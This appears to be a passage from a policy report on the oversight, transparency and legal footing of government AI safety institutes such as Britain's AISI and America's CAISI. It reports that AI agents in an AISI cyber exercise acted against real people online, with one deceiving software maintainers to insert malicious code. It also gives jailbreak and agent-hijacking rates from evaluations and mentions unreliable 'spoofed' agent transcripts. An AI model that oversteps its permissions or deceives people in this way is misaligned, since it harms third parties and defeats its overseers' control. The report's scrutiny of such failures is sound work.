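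Campaigners and opposition MPs objected to leaving ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act because it would spend hundreds of millions of pounds of public money. DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA, is subject to the US Freedom of Information Act and at the time received only a few dozen requests a year. Britain's existing exemptions already protected commercial secrets and unfinished research. Parliament still passed the bill without adding ARIA to the list of bodies covered by the British Act.

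The objectors had the better case on the burden, because a few dozen requests would take up very little staff time at an agency with a budget that size. The risk of embarrassment was probably closer to the real reason. An agency that expects many projects to fail may choose safer ones if each failure becomes a newspaper story. But Parliament could have excluded only the research and left information about suppliers and conflicts of interest open to requests.

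ARIA's first chief executive, Ilan Gur, told MPs that the exemption was "not a mandate to operate in secret". He said that ARIA publishes the idea behind each programme early and invites comments online (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). For its research on cooling the climate, ARIA set up an outside committee with access to all project information. The committee can't stop a project, but it can voice concerns publicly at any time without ARIA's permission.

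That is an unusually strong promise, and AISI could copy it. But ARIA chose which programme would have such a committee. During the Clifford affair, outsiders had no right to ask ARIA for its licence with Anthropic.

The public can still get information about ARIA in other ways. The department that sponsors ARIA is subject to the Act, so anyone can ask it for its emails with ARIA or its assessment of Clifford's conflict of interest. Universities that receive ARIA grants are also subject to the Act. Separate regulations give access to environmental information, which should cover outdoor climate experiments. ARIA must also publish accounts that the National Audit Office examines.

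### What Australia released about Anthropic

Australia's industry department, which houses the country's AI Safety Institute, has released an official briefing on an AI company. Australian agencies must publish in a disclosure log most of what they release to requesters, so anyone can read it. In 2026 the department's log included three sets of papers about the government's dealings with Anthropic.

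The fullest set, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Anthropic AI MOU* (2026), contains most of a ministerial briefing for a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 1 April. Officials consulted the AI Safety Institute on the briefing. Under "What we want", they listed Anthropic's investment in Australia first, then the signing of a memorandum of understanding, then the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Under "What they want", officials released one point, about Amodei's views and investment opportunities, and blacked out another.

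The memorandum provides for technical exchanges with the institute on the abilities and risks of new models. It has no legal effect and promises Anthropic no favours in procurement, grants or regulation. The government planned to publish it anyway. The briefing is more useful because it explains that the memorandum would work like a "head agreement", under which departments might negotiate detailed arrangements on safety. Any terms on access to models would presumably be in those later documents.

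The papers also show that Anthropic was consulted on the department's expectations for data-centre developers, a policy that would apply to the company. On 12 March an official noted a commitment to send Anthropic a draft. The government published the final version eleven days later, and Anthropic agreed in the memorandum to follow it. Consulting a large investor is normal, but without these papers the public would not have known how closely the talks on the policy and the memorandum overlapped.

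Officials blacked out the briefing's "sensitivities" because release might damage international relations. They also withheld a paper titled "Engagement Architecture" as internal deliberation, and notes of a meeting with Anthropic on grounds that included confidentiality. They released an Axios article about Anthropic's Washington office.

A second set of documents, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting Brief* (2026), includes the agenda for a one-hour technical meeting on AI safety. Anthropic and officials planned to discuss how the company tests for misuse, how it monitors models after release, and how it would report a crisis affecting public safety. Officials removed the title of another 15-minute item on security grounds. The public still doesn't know what the two sides agreed about crisis reporting.

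The third set, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), consists of emails with Anthropic. Officials deleted nearly everything as exempt or outside the scope of the request. Most of the remaining text is about arranging meetings on copyright.

In the emails, officials blacked out parts of a subject line ending "for further discussion". In the first set, a message sent at the same minute has the full subject, "Updated MOU and Confidentiality Deed for further discussion". Evidently, one official withheld words that another considered harmless. The full subject line shows that the two sides were negotiating a confidentiality deed alongside the memorandum, and the deed's terms could determine what the public can learn about later cooperation.

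The releases are informative about the government's aims but contain little of what Anthropic told it. The public knows even less about the origins of Britain's own memorandum with Anthropic.

### When the institute is a charity or an association

A body's legal form can keep its files from the public even when the state pays for its work. The British Freedom of Information Act covers companies that public authorities wholly own. That should include the Alan Turing Institute, because universities and a research council founded it. So, oddly, the Act probably covers a charity with its own trustees but not ARIA, an agency that Parliament created.

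Canada's access law covers the innovation department but not the charity CIFAR. A requester could ask the department for its grant agreement with CIFAR and any reports it received, but could not demand the notes of CIFAR's reviewers unless the department had copies. Some laws go slightly further. Britain's also covers documents that a contractor holds on a department's behalf, so a department can't avoid a request by leaving its files with a consultant.

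China's rules on open government information apply mainly to administrative bodies, so they probably don't cover the China AI Safety and Development Association. They do cover the industry ministry, which oversees one of the association's members, but the ministry can refuse to release state secrets. Singapore has no general freedom-of-information law. Its AI Verify Foundation publishes its testing tools, but citizens have no general right to see its correspondence with IMDA, the agency that owns it.

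### What the European Ombudsman can reach

Requests for documents from the EU's AI Office go to the European Commission, which has 15 working days to reply. It can withhold documents to protect public security, commercial interests or an unfinished decision. A requester can ask it to reconsider, then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court. Records of tests on general-purpose models will be difficult to obtain. The AI Act imposes its own duty of confidentiality, and EU courts have let the Commission presume that releasing certain investigation files would do harm. The office's powers to enforce the rules on those models began only in August 2026, so the courts have had little time to decide whether that presumption covers the test records.

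The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman, who can inspect the Commission's files and criticise poor administration but can't order it to act. The inquiry into AI standards was useful mainly because it made the Commission explain, for example, who would assess the drafts.

The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC because they are private organisations, so in its inquiry it could only ask the Commission to press them for more openness. The public can still request the Commission's copies of their documents and, since the Public.Resource.Org judgment, can also obtain the finished standards.

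Britain's parliamentary ombudsman could in principle investigate AISI because it is part of the Cabinet Office. A complainant must normally go through an MP and show that bad administration caused her an injustice. A scientist whose grant application AISI lost might qualify, but a citizen who thinks AISI tested a model badly would struggle to show that she had suffered an injustice.

### Why courts seldom review an institute's advice

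A court reviewing a public body's decision usually examines whether the body had the power to make it and followed a fair and rational procedure. AISI and CAISI make few decisions about AI models that a court could review in this way. If AISI reports that a chatbot helps users make weapons, the report does not change the developer's legal rights. The developer may lose customers, but only because they chose to react to the report.

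Tobacco companies sued over a 1993 US government report that classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. They won at first, but in 2002 an appeal court threw out the case because the report had no direct legal consequences and the harm came from how other people responded to it. An AI company suing over a CAISI assessment would face the same objection.

English judges are somewhat more flexible and have sometimes reviewed official guidance that misstated the law. A claimant still needs a sufficient interest in the matter, and judges are reluctant to second-guess scientific opinion. A claimant who wanted AISI to do more testing would have an even weaker case, because no statute requires it to test anything.

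Courts can examine an institute's ordinary administrative decisions. A losing bidder for an AISI contract can challenge the award, and a dismissed employee can go to an employment tribunal. The European AI Office is different because the Commission can fine AI companies based on the Office's work. A fined company can ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce the fine, and the judges can examine the evidence behind it.

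### Staff who report wrongdoing

An employee may be the only person outside the leadership who knows that someone has suppressed a finding. Mint reports that AISI's staff talk privately about their worries over new AI systems, and that many want more government intervention. They keep this private partly because of their non-disclosure agreements. As civil servants, they must also be politically impartial, so they can't campaign for a law that their ministers oppose.

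Under Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, an employer can't lawfully punish a worker for properly reporting a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or an attempt to conceal any of these. A confidentiality clause can't legally prevent such a report. It is safest for the worker to report to a manager or minister, and civil servants can also take some complaints to the Civil Service Commission. The conditions for telling a journalist are much stricter. Workers lose the protection if they commit an offence by speaking, for instance under the Official Secrets Act, and the 1998 Act doesn't cover people who work for GCHQ.

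If a minister delayed an AISI report to avoid embarrassing an investor, the delay alone might not breach any legal duty, because no law requires AISI to publish. An evaluator who wanted to speak out would have to argue that the delay concealed a danger to health or safety. That argument would be plausible for a model that helps people make pathogens, but much less so for one that gives biased political answers. She would have to judge this before speaking, and could lose her job if she judged wrongly.

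CAISI's staff have somewhat broader protection on paper. US law also covers reports of gross mismanagement and abuse of authority, and a federal non-disclosure agreement must state that it doesn't override these rights. Employees can take classified information to an inspector general, though not to the press. But the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against them, is vulnerable to political pressure, and President Trump dismissed its head in 2025.

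## Can outsiders check an institute's findings and its own conduct?

A scientist who doubts an institute's report on an AI model can check it without a subpoena or a leaked document by repeating the test, if she has the model and enough published detail. Her check threatens the institute's independence less than a minister's review would, because she can't dismiss anyone or cut a budget. But if she gets a different result, it could badly damage the institute's reputation.

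### What it takes to repeat a test

Suppose an institute reports that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking puzzles. To check this, an outsider needs the puzzles, the exact version of the model, the settings, the scoring rules and preferably a record of every attempt. With that record, she could see whether the model failed because a puzzle was too hard or because the software crashed.

The settings include the instructions the model receives with each task, the software that lets it use tools, the amount of text it may process, and whether the developer's safety filters are on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model, shows that these settings can affect scores. CAISI used the developer's own prompt for mathematics problems, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, also tend to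 be lower than other evaluators', probably because the settings differ.

Researchers have tried to standardise what evaluators disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires a report to state at least which version of the model the evaluators tested. For full marks, a developer that tested only an earlier version must also estimate how the released version's abilities differ. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports by three leading developers with STREAM and found that the reports gave many details inconsistently and left out a few.

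CAISI discloses a lot when it publishes. Its GLM-5.2 report gives the model version, the processing budgets, the agent software and benchmark scores with standard errors. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, and CAISI ran it on its own servers. CAISI also reproduced two of the developer's scores to check its set-up.

An outsider with enough computing power could therefore repeat the tests that use public benchmarks, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI keeps the tasks private for PortBench, a programming benchmark, and for its tests of safeguards and resistance to hijacking, so outsiders could not repeat those. The report also contains no records of individual attempts.

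In June the administration ordered a halt on publication, but CAISI (2026) released this assessment on 17 July, so the halt had at least one exception. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes the halt as a pause while officials carried out the president's June executive order.

That order could permanently prevent outsiders from checking some tests. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Ted Budd is a Republican senator, so the request came from the president's own party.

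### What Inspect makes repeatable

AISI's main contribution to outside checking is Inspect, testing software that it released for free in 2024. An Inspect evaluation has a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the answers. Inspect also saves a log of each attempt. Anyone with the tasks and the model can run the same evaluation, or change one setting to see whether the result holds.

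CAISI also uses Inspect. When it evaluated GLM-5.2, it ran most of its agent tests with Inspect's built-in agent, used an Inspect version of a science benchmark that AISI lists on its website, and rebuilt a public hacking benchmark in Inspect. Sharing the software removes one source of disagreement between the two institutes' results, but an error in it could affect both.

Outsiders can't use Inspect to check a result if they don't have access to the model. Few had access to the Mythos preview, which completed AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, so by a standard calculation that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

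Outsiders also can't get the model versions with safety filters switched off that the institutes test. CAISI used such versions of three American models to measure their full abilities. An ordinary customer who repeated those tests might get a lower score because the filters blocked some of the answers.

Some tasks are too dangerous to publish. Even harmless tasks lose their value once published, because developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not. An institute could still let approved researchers run its private tasks in a secure room. NIST has announced a programme that will give researchers a "sequestered testbed", which might serve this purpose.

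The companies provide another partial check. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. A company has little reason to confirm a fault in its own product unless the fault is real. But the company chooses which faults to list, so this check can confirm AISI's successes without revealing AISI's mistakes.

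### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In his AI Action Plan, the president had told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, so the choice of subject was political.

CAISI compared American and DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.

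The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that model were also 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

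In the same announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI was more careful. MeriTalk quotes it as saying that including a model did not mean it was superior to any other "on any specific task or in general", and warning that the measurements had known limitations.

Press coverage also changed some of the numbers. MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable American model, but NIST had written that the American model cost 35% less, which makes the DeepSeek model about 54% more expensive.

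Hartford (2025), a developer of uncensored AI models, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He complained that nobody could verify the private benchmarks, that CAISI had tested for Chinese bias but not American bias, and that it had not included other open models. He also accused NIST of confusing DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, with its downloadable models, which can run without sending data to anyone.

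Hartford is right that outsiders can't verify a private benchmark. His point about bias is also fair, since a test of Chinese narratives can't show whether American models repeat their own government's views. But CAISI did include another open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. NIST's announcement gives a single jailbreaking figure for the American models, so readers can't tell whether gpt-oss did worse than the rest.

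The security findings stand despite the distinction between the app and the downloadable models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloaded models on its own machines. An agent that follows instructions in an attacker's email is dangerous even if it never contacts China.

CAISI's later reports are the best evidence that it was not simply producing propaganda. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July it reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2. A unit that adjusted its findings to please the administration would probably have left out these results. CAISI also said it had chosen its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, so it could not select those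 where the model did badly.

The V4 Pro evaluation also shows how a disputed conclusion can depend on private tests. V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier by DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind by CAISI's. It scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, or within five percentage points of it, on the public programming, science and mathematics benchmarks. It scored 44% on the private PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

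An outsider can confirm that the two models are close on the public tests but has to trust CAISI for part of the gap it reports. CAISI would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained on material resembling the public questions. The pattern could also arise if PortBench happened to suit American models. Only someone with access to PortBench could rule that out.

### Did anyone reproduce the DeepSeek results?

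Other researchers have found support for two of CAISI's findings, without repeating its tests. Eight months before the evaluation, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and all of them worked, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time. These percentages are not comparable with CAISI's 94% figure, because the prompts were different and R1 was older than the model behind that figure. But both teams, using different methods, found that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker.

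The evidence on political bias is more complicated. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1's answers deviated more than those of the comparison models in all ten categories, but the version of R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services did not show this difference. A business using that version might therefore never see the behaviour that CAISI measured. Most of the comparison models were Western, and the researchers acknowledge that Eastern ones could have given a different result.

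The language of the questions also matters. In a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, CAISI found that its answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek report, and warned that the two reports' scores were not directly comparable.

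Outsiders can't reproduce all of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation while some of its benchmarks remain private. This matters because people use the findings to argue for new laws. An article in Just Security argues for restricting Chinese AI partly because a DeepSeek model never refused CAISI's requests for help with cyberattacks and fraud.

### Do institutes agree when they test together?

Another institute can often get material that an academic can't, including an unreleased model. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, in a first exercise for the international network. All three had the model and were trying to cooperate, but they reported that small differences in method could affect the results.

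The British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 the following month. On the American institute's cyber tasks, o1 did better than every model used for comparison, but on the British institute's tasks it did worse than the best of them. Both results could be right, because the tasks were different. A reader who saw only one institute's results would have thought it more settled than it was how o1's cyber ability compared with other models'.

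NIST lists a later joint exercise by AISI and CAISI, and a set of key practices and open questions on measurement from the international network. It is unclear how closely the two institutes' results agreed in that exercise. To check each other properly, they would have to run the same tasks separately and publish both sets of scores before discussing the differences. Joint tests also don't remove some weaknesses the institutes share, since both use Inspect and get unreleased models from the same few companies.

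### Who investigates AISI?

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Over the previous three days, AI agents working on a cybersecurity exercise had taken unauthorised actions on the internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. One maintainer recognised the danger and refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

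AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and made the incident public a week later, on 4 August, as Cyber Daily reported. It published a summary and a longer technical report. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had already told GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and worked with it to clean up and notify affected users. AISI also contacted others affected, and said it was investigating further with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were involved. The summary does not mention whether AISI told ministers or Parliament before publication.

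A week is quick for a government body to report its own failure, and AISI was frank about the causes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The test had no live monitoring, and AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules.

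AISI was less frank about the scale. It wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of the 122 runs, which covered seven models, went as intended. Agents broke the rules in only ten runs, but by AISI's figures, nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore broke the rules in about one in five runs, compared with one in 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To its credit, AISI published the numbers needed to calculate these rates, but it did not give the rates in its summary.

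It also wrote that the incident "occurred in a controlled evaluation" and that AISI exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. The behaviour was worth discovering, but an evaluation in which agents spent three days contacting strangers was not well controlled. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote more bluntly on his blog that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

AISI promised live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It was also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Outsiders would need to see the audit's results to know whether the July incident was the first or only the first that AISI noticed.

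AISI said it planned to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carry out an independent review, but the two were still discussing its scope. It is unclear whether METR has done the review, or whether anyone else outside AISI has examined the new safeguards.

METR had done something similar at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigators spent six days on site, unpaid, and published their findings on 26 August, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. AISI might have to restrict what METR could see, because it holds other companies' secrets and some security information. But OpenAI also has secrets to protect, and it let METR in within weeks.

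METR's investigation also suggests why an outside review would be useful. METR found that 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it examined were "spoofed", meaning that they did not reliably record what had happened. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by scanning transcripts with software and having experts read them. Nothing suggests that AISI's transcripts were false, but its staff would be checking their own system, and an outsider might think of tests that they had not considered.

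The independence of such a review also depends on who arranges it. If AISI picks the reviewer and negotiates the scope, it can leave out awkward subjects, such as which manager approved the internet access. Airlines, by comparison, don't choose who investigates their crashes. METR also works in the same small field as AISI and may want its future cooperation. Ministers could appoint the reviewer and publish the terms, but AISI is part of their government, so they might also want to avoid embarrassment. A parliamentary committee would be more independent but would need technical help.

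### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report separates a government institute from scientific judgement in a different way. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to summarise what scientists know about the abilities and risks of advanced AI. AISI and staff from Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat, which organises the work. Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, chairs the report and leads the experts who write it.

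The British government published principles and procedures for the report in 2024. Under these, the chair leads the writing, a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations advises and comments on drafts, and the secretariat provides support. The report's opening pages state that the writers, led by the chair, had full discretion over its content. The report doesn't recommend particular policies, which gives governments less reason to fight over the wording.

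These rules give the AI report's writers more freedom than their counterparts have at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which produces the best-known scientific reports for governments. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and sometimes weaken a sentence they dislike. No government has that power over the AI report. The second full report came out in February 2026 even though the United States did not back it.

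The protection is weaker for money and appointments. The British government chose Bengio as chair, and it pays for AISI's part of the secretariat. A government that disliked the report could not legitimately rewrite a chapter, but it could stop paying for the staff who organise the next edition. Staff who arrange meetings and pass on comments can also influence the text without a vote on it.

Bengio also advises AISI and its Alignment Project. These ties are relevant even if they have never influenced the text, because the writers have to assess research on AI risks, including AISI's research. Bengio could leave the passages on AISI's work to other writers.

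The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts along with the authors' responses, so readers can see which objections the authors accepted and why they rejected the others. If the AI report did the same, outsiders could check whether comments from AISI or the British government received special treatment.

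## Would a legal footing of their own make these bodies more accountable?

Between February 2025 and July 2026, the British and American governments renamed their AI institutes and changed the institutes' tasks, and Britain moved its institute to another department. Neither needed a new law to do this, because no law had created the institutes. Many reformers want a statute that would make such changes harder, but they disagree about whether it should also turn the institute into a regulator.

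### What governments changed without legislation

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", listing chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

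"Always" was an exaggeration, because the UK government's founding paper of 2023 listed skewed views and biased advice from chatbots among the harms AI could cause. The institute also planned to evaluate bias as one of AI's effects on society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had now explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope.

Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That division of labour was reasonable while one department did both jobs. But the prime minister abolished the department 17 months later, and it is unclear who took over the work on bias.

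In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and that he had launched a new team there to study criminal misuse. Both may be sensible priorities, but a minister can give such instructions to any unit of his department, even one called an institute.

In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", CDO Magazine reported, although the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

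Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that CAISI's new tasks included looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems and helping to prevent what the administration considered overreach by foreign regulators. It describes a sharp ideological break with the old institute. But MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

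Both views have some merit. NIST (2025) confirmed that the center would stay where it was, and the center continued to test models for cyber and biological risks. But guarding American companies against foreign rules is a trade negotiator's job, and a foreign government might reasonably trust the center's measurements less because the center has that role.

In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its advisory consortium, to reflect "newly expanded goals" that include innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). CAISI became CAISSI that autumn only because the president wanted a different term for AI. Tom's Hardware points out that scientists already use "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people at every mental task, and no such system exists for the center to test.

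The British transfer of July 2026 probably mattered more than any of the names. The UK government said a new AI Taskforce would drive the overall strategy for growth and public services, and the Cabinet Office would lead on AI adoption across the civil service. AISI moved with these functions "to deliver this step change". The government explained the move in terms of adoption and gave no reason specific to testing.

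Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. Burnham told MPs in September that this had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. AISI may well have gained influence from being closer to the prime minister, but it also works for the department that wants civil servants to use the products it tests. The old department had also combined testing AI products with encouraging their use, so the transfer moved an existing conflict closer to the prime minister.

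### Who decided to publish AISI's warning?

In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, AISI warned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so AI that improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". AISI also said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

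Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day, and he also decided to publish it. The government's page for the letter lists Burnham and his office after "From", although he was the recipient.

AISI's directors were probably glad to see such a blunt warning in public. The timing suggests it was part of a planned announcement. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, a day before the date on the letter, and he presented the warning along with four principles for an international agreement. His office may have requested the letter. A requested letter can still be accurate, but the public learned what AISI thought when it suited the prime minister. If AISI had reached the same conclusion in August, no law would have required it to tell anyone outside government.

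10 Downing Street also announced that day that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that Burnham was offering AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI may have suggested both ideas itself. Its staff would still find it awkward to tell an international audience that the standards were premature, because the prime minister had already announced them.

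### What happened to the British promise

The Labour Party made two separate promises about AI in 2024 that people often treat as one. Its election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. In November, after the party had won the election, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that legislation would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from government.

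Parliament could keep either promise without the other. It could force companies to submit their models to AISI while leaving AISI under a minister's orders, or give AISI its own board and budget while leaving companies free to refuse it access. Kyle wanted to keep both promises in one bill, so when the bill stalled, the plan to make AISI independent stalled too.

The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for legislation, mentioned requirements for the most powerful models but included no bill to impose them. Press reports in 2025 gave several reasons for the delay, including reluctance to act before the Trump administration and a plan for a broader bill that would also cover copyright. By December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that "competing priorities" had delayed the promised legislation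 and that Parliament still had no bill.

The government's language became more cautious in 2026. In August, Narayan did not rule out regulation but wanted to avoid "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*.

The 30 November announcement included a promise to pass a cyber security bill that will make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. But Burnham only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered to have AISI evaluate their models. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, MPs and peers have introduced a series of their own bills, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Such bills rarely become law without government support. Two years after Kyle promised to put AISI at arm's length, it was closer to the prime minister than ever.

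### Four designs

The proposals for reform fit four basic designs. The table gives a typical version of each, and a real law could mix them.

| Design | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside government | Ministers or senior officials | The parent department | Ministers | Ministers, including on what to publish |
| Arm's-length institute | A minister, sometimes with a committee's consent | A department, through a separate budget | Its own leaders, within duties set by law | Nobody on its findings, though the legislature can change its duties |
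| Institute that also regulates | As for an arm's-length institute | The government, or fees from companies | Its own leaders, within duties set by law | Courts, when a company appeals |
| Institute beside a separate regulator | Separate appointments for each body | Separate budgets for each body | The regulator asks for evidence and the institute supplies it | The regulator can reject the institute's advice, and courts can overturn the regulator's orders |

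Suppose an institute finds that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The company plans to release the model in a week, on the same day that a minister is due to open the company's new data centre. The minister would like the institute to delay its report.

If the institute is a unit inside government, she can tell its director to wait, and he would probably have to obey. If it is an arm's-length body with a legal duty to publish, the director can refuse and point to the law. The public then gets the warning in time, but the company can release the model anyway.

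An institute that also regulates could order the company to delay the release. It would then have to defend its test in court, and the company would know this when deciding how much to show the testers. A separate regulator would give the order after the institute passed on its finding. But separating the two protects nobody if the institute is still a unit inside government, because the minister could stop the finding before it reached the regulator.

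### What reformers propose

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Commons business committee favoured a separate regulator. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the regulator could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training, prohibit a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would provide the technical evidence for that decision.

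This is a good division of responsibility. A scientist can estimate how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but voters can't remove her if they disagree with her about how much risk is tolerable. But the plan depends on AISI's evidence reaching the regulator and Parliament unaltered, so it would need to protect AISI as well as create a regulator. Otherwise ministers could set the limit and also control the evidence about whether a company had exceeded it.

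The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, had made a broader proposal in September. The committee wants a single independent oversight body, created by statute, to write codes of practice, hear public concerns and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It is unclear what would happen to AISI. The new body would deal with discrimination and privacy, which AISI mostly leaves to others.

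LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reports that the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should "set policy" as well as enforce it. That could leave more of the value judgements to officials than the business committee's plan would. MPs would also find it harder to know whom to blame for a bad policy, since a minister could say the regulator had made it.

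ControlAI, a campaign group, would make AISI itself the regulator, with power to enforce safety standards. The LabourList article proposes the same, along with a ban on pursuing AI that is smarter than people. Britain wouldn't have to build up the expertise twice, but AISI would be asking companies for early access to their models while looking for evidence of an offence. ControlAI's plan also placed its "independent" regulator under DSIT, which no longer exists. If AISI had become a regulator on those terms, the prime minister might still have been able to choose its new parent department in July 2026.

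American proposals mostly keep the center inside government but give it a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved a bill of this kind from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise funding for the center. The committee had approved a similar bill in 2024, but it never became law, although more than 60 companies and other organisations had urged Congress to pass one before the end of that year.

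The 2026 bill will also expire in January if Congress doesn't pass it by then. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who promise many investigations of AI companies. Some were also lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own committees' control of the subject. A majority in one chamber could investigate the center, but a new law would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

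A law that only named the center and authorised its budget would not change much. The commerce secretary could no longer abolish it by announcement, but he could still choose its director and hold back its reports. To prevent another halt on publication like the one in June 2026, Congress would have to require the center by law to publish its reports, with an exception for dangerous details.

OpenAI has proposed giving the center a much bigger role. Under its June 2026 blueprint, the center would evaluate the most capable models whether or not their developers agreed. But its job would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments", according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. This combination of compulsory testing and voluntary compliance is unusual. It would solve the problem of access, at least for American models, but developers would still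 make the final decision about deployment.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

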